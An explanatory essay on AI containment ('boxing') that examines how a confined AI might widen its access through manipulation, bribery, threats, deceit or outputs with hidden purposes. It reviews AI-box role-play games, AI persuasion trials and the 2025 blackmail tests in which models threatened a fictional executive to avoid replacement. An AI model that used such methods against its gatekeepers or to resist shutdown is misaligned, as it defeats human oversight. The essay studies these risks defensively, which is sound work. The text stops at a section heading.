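# Trojan horses, manipulation, bribery and deceit: how a boxed AI might extend its control, and what limits it without a physical foothold

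## What is a boxed AI, and what would count as a physical foothold?

A boxed AI is an AI system whose operators let it act on the world only through a restricted channel to a few people. When nobody can be sure what a powerful system would do without restrictions, its operators can run it in isolation as a safety measure, read what it produces and decide what to use. Writers have argued about this arrangement since the early 1990s. Critics hold that a clever enough system could achieve its aims by manipulating, bribing or deceiving the people who communicate with it, or by giving them something useful with a hidden purpose. Others answer that all of these methods can fail, and that a system without its own machines, laboratories or power supply still depends on people who can refuse to help.

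### The set-up

Suppose a company runs a very capable AI on a single computer in a locked room. The computer has no network connection and controls no equipment. Six employees type requests at a terminal and read the AI's text replies. They might ask for a piece of software, a component design or a plan for reorganising deliveries, and they pass some of the answers to colleagues who use them. The head of the group can authorise extra terminals or an internet connection.

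The *box* is the whole set of barriers, including the rule about who may sit at the terminal. A *channel* is any route by which the system's output reaches people or machines outside, such as the terminal or a program that an employee copies onto another computer. A *gatekeeper* is a person who talks to the system and can widen its access or act on its output. All six employees are gatekeepers, since even one with no authority over the internet connection can install a program. An *oracle* is a boxed AI that its operators use only to answer questions, which is how the company uses this one.

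*AI Boxing (Containment)*, an encyclopedia entry by Bloom and Multicore on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, names two challenges for such a scheme: preventing the system from interacting with the world, and preventing it from convincing someone to let it out. Locks and missing cables help with the first but not the second, which a handful of role-played experiments have tried to study. But "letting it out" is too narrow a description of what could go wrong, because the six employees might do what the system steers them towards without ever opening the box.

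### What the system could gain

The smallest gain for a boxed AI is influence over one decision. For example, staff ask it which of two suppliers to use, and its answer steers them towards one for a reason they don't know about. The box is intact and the AI has no more access than before.

Wider access is a different kind of gain. If the head of the group approves the internet connection, the system can reach many more people and machines until somebody disconnects it.

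Then there is independence from people, meaning that the system could carry on even if everyone who knew about it stopped cooperating. This is where a *physical foothold* comes in: a lasting ability to act on matter, through robots, laboratories, factories or power supplies, without needing people to agree each time. The definition is demanding, and some cases that sound like footholds fail it:

- An engineer builds one component from the system's design. Matter has moved, but the engineer can decline to build the next one.
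- The staff let the system steer a robot arm for a supervised afternoon. It needs no approval for each movement, but the ability ends when they pull the plug.
- The system has a permanent internet connection. It can send messages and run programs, while other people still make the deliveries, repair the hardware and keep the electricity on.

An automated plant would count as a physical foothold if the system ran it, supplied it with power and could keep people from shutting it down. Cases between that plant and the locked room differ by degree. The awkward one involves no robots, only gatekeepers who approve every request without reading it. A person agrees each time on paper, but the definition means little unless that person might actually refuse.

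Showing that a system could sway a decision therefore doesn't show that it could do without people. That influence could still be harmful, because a single decision can be very large, such as whether to install a new program on every computer the company owns.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest version of the problem concerns ordinary software. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants it to do its job without passing the data to anyone else, especially the program's owner. The obvious rule is total isolation, which forbids the confined program from calling any other program. Lampson thought this "quite impractical", because even innocuous requests to the operating system can carry information out.

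A program can leak data by encoding it in the customer's bill if the program's owner receives a copy. Restricting the bill's format reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it is much harder. A program can also send a message by varying how heavily it loads the computer, which another program can detect through changes in performance. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel and the load a covert one, because nobody intended it for communication. He proposed letting the customer determine everything the program puts into both channels, with the operating system enforcing those choices. A customer willing to tolerate some leakage could more easily limit its rate.

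Much of this applies to the locked room, especially the lesson that channels are hard to list completely, but the danger is different. Lampson's definition exempts whatever the program tells its caller, because the caller is the party who needs protecting. In the company's case, the callers are the six employees, and the worry is what the permitted text leads them to do. Lampson did mention that a program might not perform as advertised. He saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program, but noted that the customer would at least have the incorrect outputs as evidence. That evidence helps only customers who can tell that the outputs are incorrect, and employees who consult a system because it knows more than they do may not be able to.

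The proposal to confine superhuman AI goes back at least to 1986, when Eric Drexler argued that people could constrain such machines with rules or physical confinement, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied that "confinement is intrinsically impractical". He compared the AI to a person locked in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner, given years of their own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

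At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thought takes the masters about half a minute. But if the masters take an hour to answer a message, the prisoner waits more than a century, and anything the masters build or test runs at their speed, so the prisoner has very little information to work with despite having almost unlimited time to think. The analogy also leaves out what the advice would be and why the masters would follow it unchecked, so it illustrates the worry but doesn't show that confinement must fail.

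Vinge also argued that if the rules built into a machine's mind were strict enough to be safe, they would make it less able than unrestricted versions, so human competition would favour the dangerous ones. This argument has held up better. The same reasoning applies to a box, even one that never leaks, if operators find that it makes the AI less useful.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described the ideal as a "leakproof" singularity ("singularity" is a common name for runaway growth in machine intelligence). People would create advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak out, and observe it there before deciding whether to give it access to ours. Chalmers then explained why no one can fully achieve this. An AI that affects no one is useless, and merely observing it lets some information out. The operators would also have to stop information from leaking in,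 because a system that understood human psychology could use that knowledge against its observers. This looks especially hard now, because if the company's system is a language model, it learned from an enormous body of human writing before anyone put it in the locked room. Chalmers still thought the approach was worth using on early, less capable systems.

*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) takes up Chalmers's problem, defines the "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposes a protocol for a more secure confinement environment. Yampolskiy claims only that the protocol might delay the harm while people benefit from the system.

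In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined how operators might control an oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They saw no strong reason to think that human-level intelligence is an upper limit, and they worried that a system well above it would have great power to direct the future according to possibly flawed goals. They focused on the oracle as a narrower proposal because solving that problem in general had proved harder than expected.

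Their analysis separates control over what a system *can do* from control over what it *wants*. The first kind includes physically isolating the system, denying it any machinery, and limiting what passes between it and people. Bloom and Multicore list these among the methods that this paper and Yampolskiy's discuss, along with periodic resets of the system's memory. Lampson similarly required a confined program to carry nothing over from one call to the next. The second kind means shaping the system's goals so that it doesn't try to defeat the barriers.

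Controlling an AI with barriers and controlling it through its goals have different weaknesses. A barrier has to withstand every attempt the AI makes to get past it, but people can inspect it. An AI with good goals would not make those attempts, but goals are much harder to check from outside, and a system with bad goals has every reason to answer questions as a system with good ones would. Restricting an AI to answering questions limits what it can do, but it could still use its answers to pursue bad goals. *Thinking inside the box* concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous.

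### Two things to keep in view

The company example doesn't explain why the system would work against its staff. The literature mostly assumes hostile aims for the sake of argument, which is reasonable when testing whether a safety measure would hold, since a box matters most when the system inside has bad aims. But the conclusions then depend on that assumption. Evidence that a hostile system could persuade an employee doesn't show that any particular system is hostile. The argument also doesn't require the system to have desires in the human sense. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses words like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes, and "want" can be read the same way here.

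Most AI systems in use in 2026 are not boxed. Staufer and colleagues documented 30 prominent AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. Of these, 12 were chat applications with tools, 5 operated a browser or a device, and 13 automated business work. To qualify, an agent needed write access to a computer and the ability to choose its own tools. Staufer and colleagues note that an agent can cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output. They found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, so outsiders will often struggle to judge how tightly a developer restrains its agent.

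The index included only systems that act, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all AI systems do. But an ordinary chat assistant that only produces text isn't boxed in the sense used here either, because it talks to the general public rather than to six people in one building. Write access to a computer is still far from a physical foothold. An agent that can edit files and fill in web forms has wider access than the company's system, but it still relies on people for its hardware and electricity. The boxed case remains worth studying because it removes direct digital access, which lets us examine the human link by itself.

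### Four means

*Manipulation* changes what someone believes or wants by going around their judgement, where honest persuasion gives them reasons to weigh. *Bribery* offers a person a benefit in return for breaking a rule or widening the system's access. Threats go with it, since a threat also puts a price on the gatekeeper's choice. *Deceit* causes false beliefs, for example about the system's aims or abilities. A *Trojan horse* is a useful output, such as a design, program or plan, that also serves a hidden purpose of the AI. (Computer security uses the same name for a type of malware, and some AI researchers use it for a concealed trigger inside a model. Neither is meant here.)

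| Means | What it asks of the human | Does the human know that they are crossing a line? |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | To come round to the system's wishes and act on them | Partly: they may know that they are bending a rule, but not that something has bypassed their judgement |
| Bribery, including threats | To break a rule for a benefit, or to avoid a harm | Yes |
| Deceit | To act sensibly on a false belief | Usually not |
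| Trojan horse | To use a helpful answer as intended | No, and they may be breaking no rule |

The last column has practical consequences. An employee who is offered a bribe knows what it is, can report it, and has reason to fear discovery. But an employee who installs a useful program is just doing their job, so rules about staff conduct don't help and somebody has to examine the program itself. The categories also overlap. A promise the system can't keep is both a bribe and a deceit, and a Trojan horse always involves some concealment.

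Manipulation is the hardest of the four to recognise. The head of the group may believe that approving the internet connection was a considered decision, and colleagues who read the transcript afterwards may agree. A harmless system with a good case for a connection might have made a very similar argument.

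## Can a system that only talks persuade people to widen its access?

The head of the group in the company example could approve an internet connection after a single conversation. For years, the main evidence on whether talk alone could win that approval came from a role-playing game that a few dozen people played over text chat. The game is poor evidence, although the gatekeeper's decision whether to let the AI out is roughly the right one to study. Researchers have since run large and much more careful experiments on how well AI systems persuade people, but these asked much less of people than letting an AI out.

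### The AI-box games

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, was arguing with people who thought a sealed computer would keep such a system safe. They told him they could always say no, whatever it said. Yudkowsky proposed a test in which he would play the AI, the doubter would play the gatekeeper, and they would talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper still hadn't let him out, Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper $10. The gatekeeper could resolve beforehand never to give in.

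Nathan Russell played in March 2002 and let Yudkowsky out. David McFadzean knew about that game, thought it proved nothing, and let him out in July with $20 at stake. Yudkowsky's later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) describes three more games, played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. The usual tally of three wins and two losses is therefore right, but it combines games with very different stakes.

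Justin Corwin also played the AI in 26 games, with no time limit, against people he approached himself, and got out in many but not all of them. An internet forum member called Tuxedage lost a first game as the AI. Tuxedage (2013), in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, then reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, against a player called SoundLogic. Tuxedage later lost two games as the AI against the highest bidders for a match, then won two more, finishing 2013 with three wins and three losses in that role. Even so, Tuxedage thought gatekeepers should win by default and called the exceptions a "statistical anomaly".

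In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch (2024) described giving in to a housemate called Ra after about four hours. Datawitch had been sure that losing to an ordinary human was impossible.

### What the rules leave out

Yudkowsky wrote down full rules only after the second game. The first two games had just a time limit and a promise of secrecy, although he says he followed the rules he later wrote down for the AI player.

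The AI player can promise or threaten anything inside the story but can't offer the gatekeeper real money or arrange real threats. The gatekeeper must also let the AI out knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking them into typing the words doesn't count, and neither does getting them to allow a limited internet connection or accept a blueprint for a manufacturing device, though a real AI could obviously use either to escape. So the game leaves out real bribery and Trojan horses, but it does test manipulation and any deceit that leads to a knowing release.

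Counting only whether the AI was released therefore misses other concessions that widen its access, even enormous ones. One later AI player lost under Yudkowsky's rules after two hours and twenty minutes of what felt like dealing with a bureaucracy. By then the gatekeeper had, within the story, granted access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and round-the-clock video from people's phones, and had released microscopic robots that the AI had designed.

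But the rules also remove most of the safeguards a real box would have. The gatekeeper has sole authority to release the AI and can't consult friends or refer the decision to a committee. If they ask for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. If they want to test the AI's cure for cancer, the AI player decides what the test shows. They can be stubborn and illogical, and can drop out of character, but they have to keep talking until the time is up. Yudkowsky suggested versions with several gatekeepers, or with a judge to decide whether a gift was a Trojan horse, but said he didn't have time to run them.

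With both sides handicapped like this, we can infer very little from a win rate about how often a real box would fail. The game was a response to the narrower claim that no words could move a person who had firmly decided to refuse. One genuine release is enough to refute that claim. The refutation is stronger because a human played the AI, and a much more capable system could presumably do at least as well in the same chat.

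### How far to trust the games

The players have kept nearly all the conversations secret. In July 2002 Yudkowsky explained that people who read them would say they wouldn't have been convinced, and would go on believing it couldn't happen to them. This is plausible, because an argument chosen for one gatekeeper may look weak to everyone else, and readers never see what the AI player would have tried on them. Another reason, from Datawitch, is that the conversation was personal and would have gone differently without privacy.

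Secrecy greatly weakens the evidence, though. Several commenters on Datawitch's account pointed out that a gatekeeper might give in for reasons that nobody guarding a dangerous machine would have, such as hoping that a reported escape would make the public take AI risk more seriously. Yudkowsky denied bribing anyone or breaking the spirit of the game, and wrote that there was no clever trick. One forum member read the log of Tuxedage's game against SoundLogic and confirmed that it followed the rules. A commenter also proposed that a trusted third party read the logs and report only whether explanations like these apply, which seems an easy way to make the games more informative.

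The results also depend on who played. In 2002 Yudkowsky's policy was to accept only people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, whereas Datawitch was already certain that a real superintelligence could get out. Not all games are made public, either. Two people who commented on Datawitch's loss had played as gatekeepers and won, and one of them wondered whether others don't bother to report such "predictable" wins. If so, published games overstate how often the AI player succeeds. Yudkowsky's five games would be a tiny sample even if he had chosen his opponents at random, since three wins in five are consistent with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

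What the gatekeeper stands to lose may matter most. The gatekeeper who lost the first of the high-stakes games later wrote that they had intended not to care about the money, because they wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. They doubted that he could beat anyone with a real motive to win, and Yudkowsky lost both of the games that followed. Alexei, one of the two gatekeepers who beat Tuxedage in the auctioned games, stood to pay $750 for losing. He had written beforehand that it wasn't that hard to say no, and another forum member had replied that not understanding how people lose might be a good predictor of losing. After Datawitch's defeat, a commenter offered to play gatekeeper and put up at least $10,000 against a challenger's $1,000, and predicted that nobody would accept.

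This looks like evidence that people hold out better when they have something to lose by giving in, but it is only tentative. The people who offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars struck him as merely curious, so his opponents changed along with the stakes. A real gatekeeper would also have more to fear from releasing the AI than a player in an experiment, but more to gain as well, because a promised cure for cancer might be real.

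When someone asked SoundLogic whether letting the AI out still seemed right, SoundLogic said that after a fair bit of thought it didn't, and described the game as having induced a phase. The win counts don't show this change of mind. A week's delay might have stopped that release, but the rules let the AI player skip the week. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems about right. They are a reason to distrust anyone who is certain they could resist, but they don't provide a usable estimate of how often such people would fail.

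### What the large trials found

The best measurements come from four experiments by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford and the London School of Economics. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They registered their plans in advance and went to unusual lengths to find good human competitors.

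In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human.

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points relative to that comparison group. The table gives their lead over each group of humans.

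| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 8.2 |
| 87 winners from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of live practice | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | About eight paid hours of research, plus practice | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 5.9 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | Two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI | 4.1 |
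| The same 43, against an AI held to human speed and length | As above | 0.0 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, they wrote longer messages with more facts, but they weren't measurably more persuasive. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

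The last row matters most for boxing. An ordinary debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced an average of 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from around 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, that number predicted persuasiveness very well.

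Even when slowed, the AI did as well as the coached debaters, who moved opinion by 9.7 points, more than any other human group. A boxed AI under the same limits would still be as persuasive, on this measure, as the best-prepared humans in the study. The experiment changed speed and length together, so an operator can't tell from it which of them to restrict.

More worryingly, inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones were. The share of a partner's claims that were false also barely correlated with whether people felt that the partner had made things up (0.05). Employees who consult a system because it knows more than they do are in much the same position.

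In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. So the AI's advantage extends to at least one kind of behaviour, though one that cost participants at most £1.

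Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants in September 2026. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who responded again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI also had no detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

How reassuring this is depends on what the AI needs. Someone can approve an internet connection in a minute, and regretting it months later doesn't undo what happened in between. A system that relies on people for deliveries and hardware repairs needs their agreement repeatedly, so fading persuasion is a bigger obstacle. However, the participants had short conversations with a stranger, whereas the six employees talk to their system every day. The researchers leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect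 or add to it.

### When people catch the system out

Some evidence suggests that familiarity can work against the AI. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for steering them to an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. An AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same job with other quiz takers. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful.

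People chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. When the assigned answer was wrong, people chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. Some people would have got those questions wrong anyway, so accuracy is easier to interpret. People working alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly, compared with 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and 62.4% when a human did. Claude misled a fair number of people even though they had a financial reason to resist and had been warned that they might need to.

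But Claude's lead over the human persuaders, about 13 percentage points at the start, shrank by roughly one point with each question. The decline came from the questions where Claude argued for a wrong answer. Once quiz takers had seen through one of those attempts, meaning they stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer, they followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. A second model, DeepSeek v3, showed a similar drop, but human persuaders showed no significant drop, for reasons that aren't clear.

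These were exploratory analyses of models from 2024, so the exact size of the drop is of little use. It is plausible, though, that the drop occurred because people discount an adviser they have caught being wrong. This protects gatekeepers only if they notice an error before the adviser asks for more access. A system that gives excellent advice for a year provides no such warning, and if anything, each good answer gives the staff another reason to trust the next one.

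In stories about boxed AI, the system often builds a detailed picture of the gatekeeper's mind and then finds exactly the right thing to say. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. Theory of mind is the ability to understand what other people believe and want. A persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by deciding which facts to reveal. In the first experiment the target was a simple program that changed its choice only when it learned facts relevant to its assigned preferences.

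OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was very good at persuading the program when it could see what the program knew and wanted, but did no better than chance when it had to find this out by asking questions. Humans did moderately well in both cases. When the targets were people instead, however, o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders, though the difference was statistically clear only when o3 could see what the targets knew and wanted.

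So a system can be very persuasive without the planning that the stories assume, which means a boxed AI would need less ability to persuade people. Moore and colleagues attribute part of the persuasion to the targets, who were cooperative and responded to rhetoric as well as to relevant facts. A gatekeeper who follows fixed criteria is a little more like the program in the first experiment. However, o3 is only one model and no longer recent, so its failure to ask the right questions is weak evidence about what newer systems can do.

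### From a changed opinion to a broken rule

None of these trials asked a trained person to break a rule at personal risk, which takes more than a change of mind. Suppose company policy forbids an internet connection and the system persuades an employee that a connection would be useful. The employee still has to conclude that this justifies breaking the policy, decide not to ask anyone else, and set up the connection knowing that they could lose their job. A shift of 13 points on a survey scale might take someone from 45 to 58, from mild opposition to mild support, and people don't usually risk their jobs for things they mildly support.

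The donation experiment is more relevant because it measured an action, but giving part of an unexpected pound to a children's charity breaks no rule and earns some approval. Hackenburg and colleagues call it low-stakes. They also cite earlier work in which an AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, and in which information-dense conversations shifted opinions most but did less to produce political action. Scaling up the opinion results to predict behaviour would therefore be unsafe, even if we had a factor to scale by.

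Prisons offer a rough comparison, which one commenter raised against Datawitch. Inmates have years to persuade their guards and strong reasons to try, yet they rarely talk their way out. Another commenter replied with examples of escapes, but those prisoners slipped away from an escort or broke out, and none of the cases clearly depended on persuasion. The comparison supports the view that ordinary people can keep refusing when an institution backs them. Its weakness is that guards don't consult prisoners for expert advice, and a prison's security doesn't depend on one guard's consent.

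The trials may also understate the danger. Their participants were talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective. An employee who has relied on a system for months no longer treats it as a stranger. More importantly, wider access might not require anyone to break a rule. The head of the group only has to be persuaded that a connection is a good idea, and the trials measured changes in judgement of this kind. A rule that no single person can waive makes the system's task much harder than one that leaves the decision to someone's discretion.

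### How persuasive could an AI become?

One argument for expecting far stronger persuasion comes from Yudkowsky, who argues that when someone can't think of anything that would convince them, it shows only that their own search hasn't found it. A system that thinks faster and knows more could search better. Some people go further and argue that because a brain is a physical system, some state of it would produce any action the person is capable of, and perhaps the right words could bring that state about. Researchers have found something similar in artificial neural networks, where some innocent-looking inputs produce wildly wrong outputs.

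The argument about imagination is a good reply to anyone who claims to be immune, but it doesn't establish that words that would persuade a gatekeeper exist, or that a system could find them. Researchers who look for strange inputs to a neural network can usually inspect its internals or test it thousands of times from the same starting point. A boxed AI can't inspect the gatekeeper's neurons, and the gatekeeper remembers its failed attempts. Even a much smarter mind may not overcome these disadvantages, just as a brilliant chess player with half the usual pieces can lose to a mediocre one.

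The opposing view is that an AI could not become much more persuasive than the most charismatic humans. Much of what looks like charisma depends on circumstances. Rasputin's influence over the Russian imperial family owed much to their belief that he could heal their son, and it didn't stop other people from murdering him. Successful persuaders also tend to have something to give, such as money, status or company, and political leaders have had posters, broadcasts and organisations to spread their message. A boxed AI starts with little of this, although what it could credibly offer is a separate question. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

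The 2026 trials found that AI systems outperform even very good human persuaders in short text conversations about policy, which rules out one version of the ceiling on persuasion. The trials don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing one's mind about a policy doesn't meet that description, and it's doubtful that making a small donation does.

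The trials also give some support to the idea of diminishing returns. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each extra point takes a larger increase in claims than the last. Going from about 12 claims to 37, roughly three times as many, gained the AI about 4 points. If the pattern continued, another 4 points would take more than 110 claims in a conversation of similar length, and at some point people stop reading. This applies only to persuasion by adding information, and a system might find a better method. But the advantage measured so far looks like the result of knowing a lot and writing very quickly.

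Limiting the system to about the persuasiveness of the best humans wouldn't be enough to keep it contained, since people sometimes talk each other into terrible decisions. Suppose each of the six employees has one conversation with the system every working day, or about 1,500 a year between them. If each conversation has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful approval, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.999^1500, or about 78%. A few box games would be too small a sample to detect a rate that low.

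A failed attempt can also get the system shut down. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and that with probability *r* an employee recognises it and has the system shut down. If neither happens, the system can try again, so its chance of eventually succeeding is *s*/(*s* + *r*). With *s* at one in a thousand and *r* at one in ten, that is about 1%. If employees recognise only one attempt in a thousand, it is 50%. The chance therefore depends on how often people notice as well as on how persuasive the system is. The quiz takers who knew the right answer did notice and became more careful, but the people discussing policy mostly couldn't tell which of the AI's claims were false.

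## What could a boxed AI offer or threaten, and would it work?

An employee who doubts that a boxed AI should have an internet connection might still approve one if the AI offered them something they wanted, such as wealth. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned that an oracle can "offer us the world", and that the offer could tempt altruists too. Choosing staff for their good character wouldn't remove the temptation, because an unselfish gatekeeper might want cures for diseases or an end to war.

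An older source, the LessWrong Wiki entry *AI boxing*, lists similar offers. The system might promise enormous wealth and power to whoever frees it, say that it needs outside resources to cure all diseases, or claim that only it can prevent a catastrophe.

Whether a bribe works depends a lot on when the employee would receive it. If the AI offers a useful answer now, the employee can read it, test it and perhaps profit from it before doing anything in return. If the AI promises wealth after its release, the employee has to break the rule against releasing it first and hope that it keeps its promise.

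### Why a promise is hard to believe

A boxed AI owns nothing, so it can't put money aside for an employee it wants to bribe, and no court would enforce a secret deal to break company policy. Human criminals can't enforce their deals in court either, but they often know each other and can retaliate against a partner who cheats. An employee who releases the AI gives up their only leverage before being paid, and the AI may have no further use for them.

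We can write the employee's choice as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the chance that the system pays, *V* the value of the payment to the employee, and *C* the expected penalty for breaking the rule. A self-interested employee accepts only if

*p* × *V* > *C*

Suppose the system promises £1 million and the employee thinks there is a 2% chance of being paid. The promise is worth £20,000 to them. If they also expect a 50% chance of getting caught, which would cost them £200,000 in lost earnings and legal trouble, then the expected cost, *C*, is £100,000 and they should refuse. To accept, they would need to think the chance of payment, *p*, was above 10%. The system could raise its offer to £10 million, but bigger promises are usually harder to believe. If *p* fell to 0.5%, the new offer would be worth only £50,000.

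There are some reasons to think *p* isn't close to zero. A very capable system might find a million pounds trivial, and it might want a reputation for keeping its word. The second reason is stronger for a system with no physical foothold, since it would still need people's help after its release, but such a system would also be less able to pay.

The calculation is very different for a desperate gatekeeper. A parent whose child has a fatal illness could easily value a 2% chance of a cure more than their career.

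They also change if the payment is itself an answer. Then *p* is close to 1, and any answer worth more than £100,000 to the employee would be enough. But the risk shifts to the system, because the employee could keep the answer and refuse the connection. The two could trade small favours so that neither risks much at a time, but each exchange would give colleagues another chance to notice.

Detection is a serious problem for a system that offers bribes, because people recognise a bribe much more easily than a misleading argument. Suppose one offer in fifty succeeds and half of all offers lead an employee to report the system and have it shut down. By the formula used earlier for repeated persuasion, the system's chance of eventually succeeding is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.5), or about 4%. These rates are invented, but the chance of success would stay low unless most people who received an offer kept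 quiet.

### Offers to someone who wants to do good

An altruist may care little about losing a job, so the penalty that deters a selfish employee won't do much to deter them. The relevant risk is the harm the system might do to everyone else.

Suppose a boxed system promises a cure that would save 10 million lives, and that if released it will deliver the cure if its aims are good but kill all 8 billion people if they are bad. If *h* is the chance that its aims are bad, release saves lives on average only if (1 − *h*) × 10 million is greater than *h* × 8 billion, which means *h* must be below about one in 800. It would be hard to justify that much confidence in a system that someone thought needed to be boxed.

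The answer depends heavily on the assumed 8 billion deaths. If a hostile system without machines or laboratories could kill at most a million people, the same calculation favours release unless *h* is above about 91%. So people who disagree about whether an altruist should accept may be disagreeing about how much harm a released system could do.

Both calculations also assume that the cure comes only with release, and the altruist should be suspicious of this. If the system knows the cure, it can type it out, and if it needs experiments, people can run them and report the results. The system could reply that working through a terminal is slow and that people are dying in the meantime. This may be true, and it is a real drawback of boxing, but it is at least as good a reason to hire more laboratory staff as to give the system an internet connection.

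The LessWrong Wiki describes another appeal, in which the system predicts a disaster, the disaster happens, and the system claims it could have prevented it if someone had let it out. A correct prediction is good evidence of the system's knowledge but very little evidence of what it would do once free. If the system wanted to prevent the disaster, it could have explained how through the terminal.

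### Threats

Threats have the same credibility problem. If a system threatens to hurt an employee once it gets out unless they release it now, the obvious response is to make sure it never gets out. The threat is also a good reason to think the system is hostile.

A threat of punishment is harder to dismiss if somebody else might open the box. The system could tell one employee that a colleague will eventually give in, and that it will then punish everyone who refused. Suppose the employee sees a 10% chance of a colleague giving in and a 10% chance of the system then carrying out the threat, and would pay £1 million to avoid the harm. Avoiding the risk is then worth £10,000 to them, well below the £100,000 expected penalty in the earlier example. Reporting the threat reduces the risk further by making a colleague less likely to release the system. The freed system would also gain nothing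 from revenge unless it planned to threaten other people later.

The wiki also lists a stranger threat, which the system wouldn't have to be released to carry out. The system says it will torture millions of conscious simulated copies of the gatekeeper, who should therefore suspect that they are one of the copies. To take this seriously, the gatekeeper would have to believe that one computer in a locked room could run those simulations and that the system knew enough about the gatekeeper to make the copies. Even then, a copy's decision wouldn't open the real box, and the real gatekeeper could switch off the computer.

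Exposure is a more ordinary danger. A system that had learned an employee's secret could reveal it to the other five through the terminal they all use. It could do this without money or release, which makes the threat more credible than most of the others.

### The 2025 blackmail tests

The 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, tested whether AI systems would make this kind of threat. Sixteen models from several developers each played Alex, an agent that read all of a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. The researchers told Alex to serve American interests. Alex then found emails showing that an executive called Kyle was about to replace it with a system that had different goals, and that he was having an affair.

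They ran this scenario 100 times per model and counted the blackmail attempts. In a second version, they gave Alex no particular goal and said that its replacement had the same priorities. These are the results for eight of the models.

| Model | Blackmail rate with conflicting goals and replacement | Blackmail rate with replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
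| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone when it faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37% when its instructions included a ban on using people's personal affairs as leverage.

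These rates measure how often models sent a threat, not whether the threats would work. Kyle was fictional, and a real executive might have responded by shutting the model down sooner. In one demonstration, the model's list of pros and cons included the risk that blackmail would backfire and leave evidence.

Alex wasn't boxed, either. It had learned the secret by reading the whole company's mail and could write to anyone. The system in the locked room has only what it learned in training and what the six employees give it. Anthropic recommends comparing what a model can see with what the people it talks to need to know. This is especially useful for a boxed system, because it can't threaten to reveal something it never learned.

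### How much the tests show about AI systems

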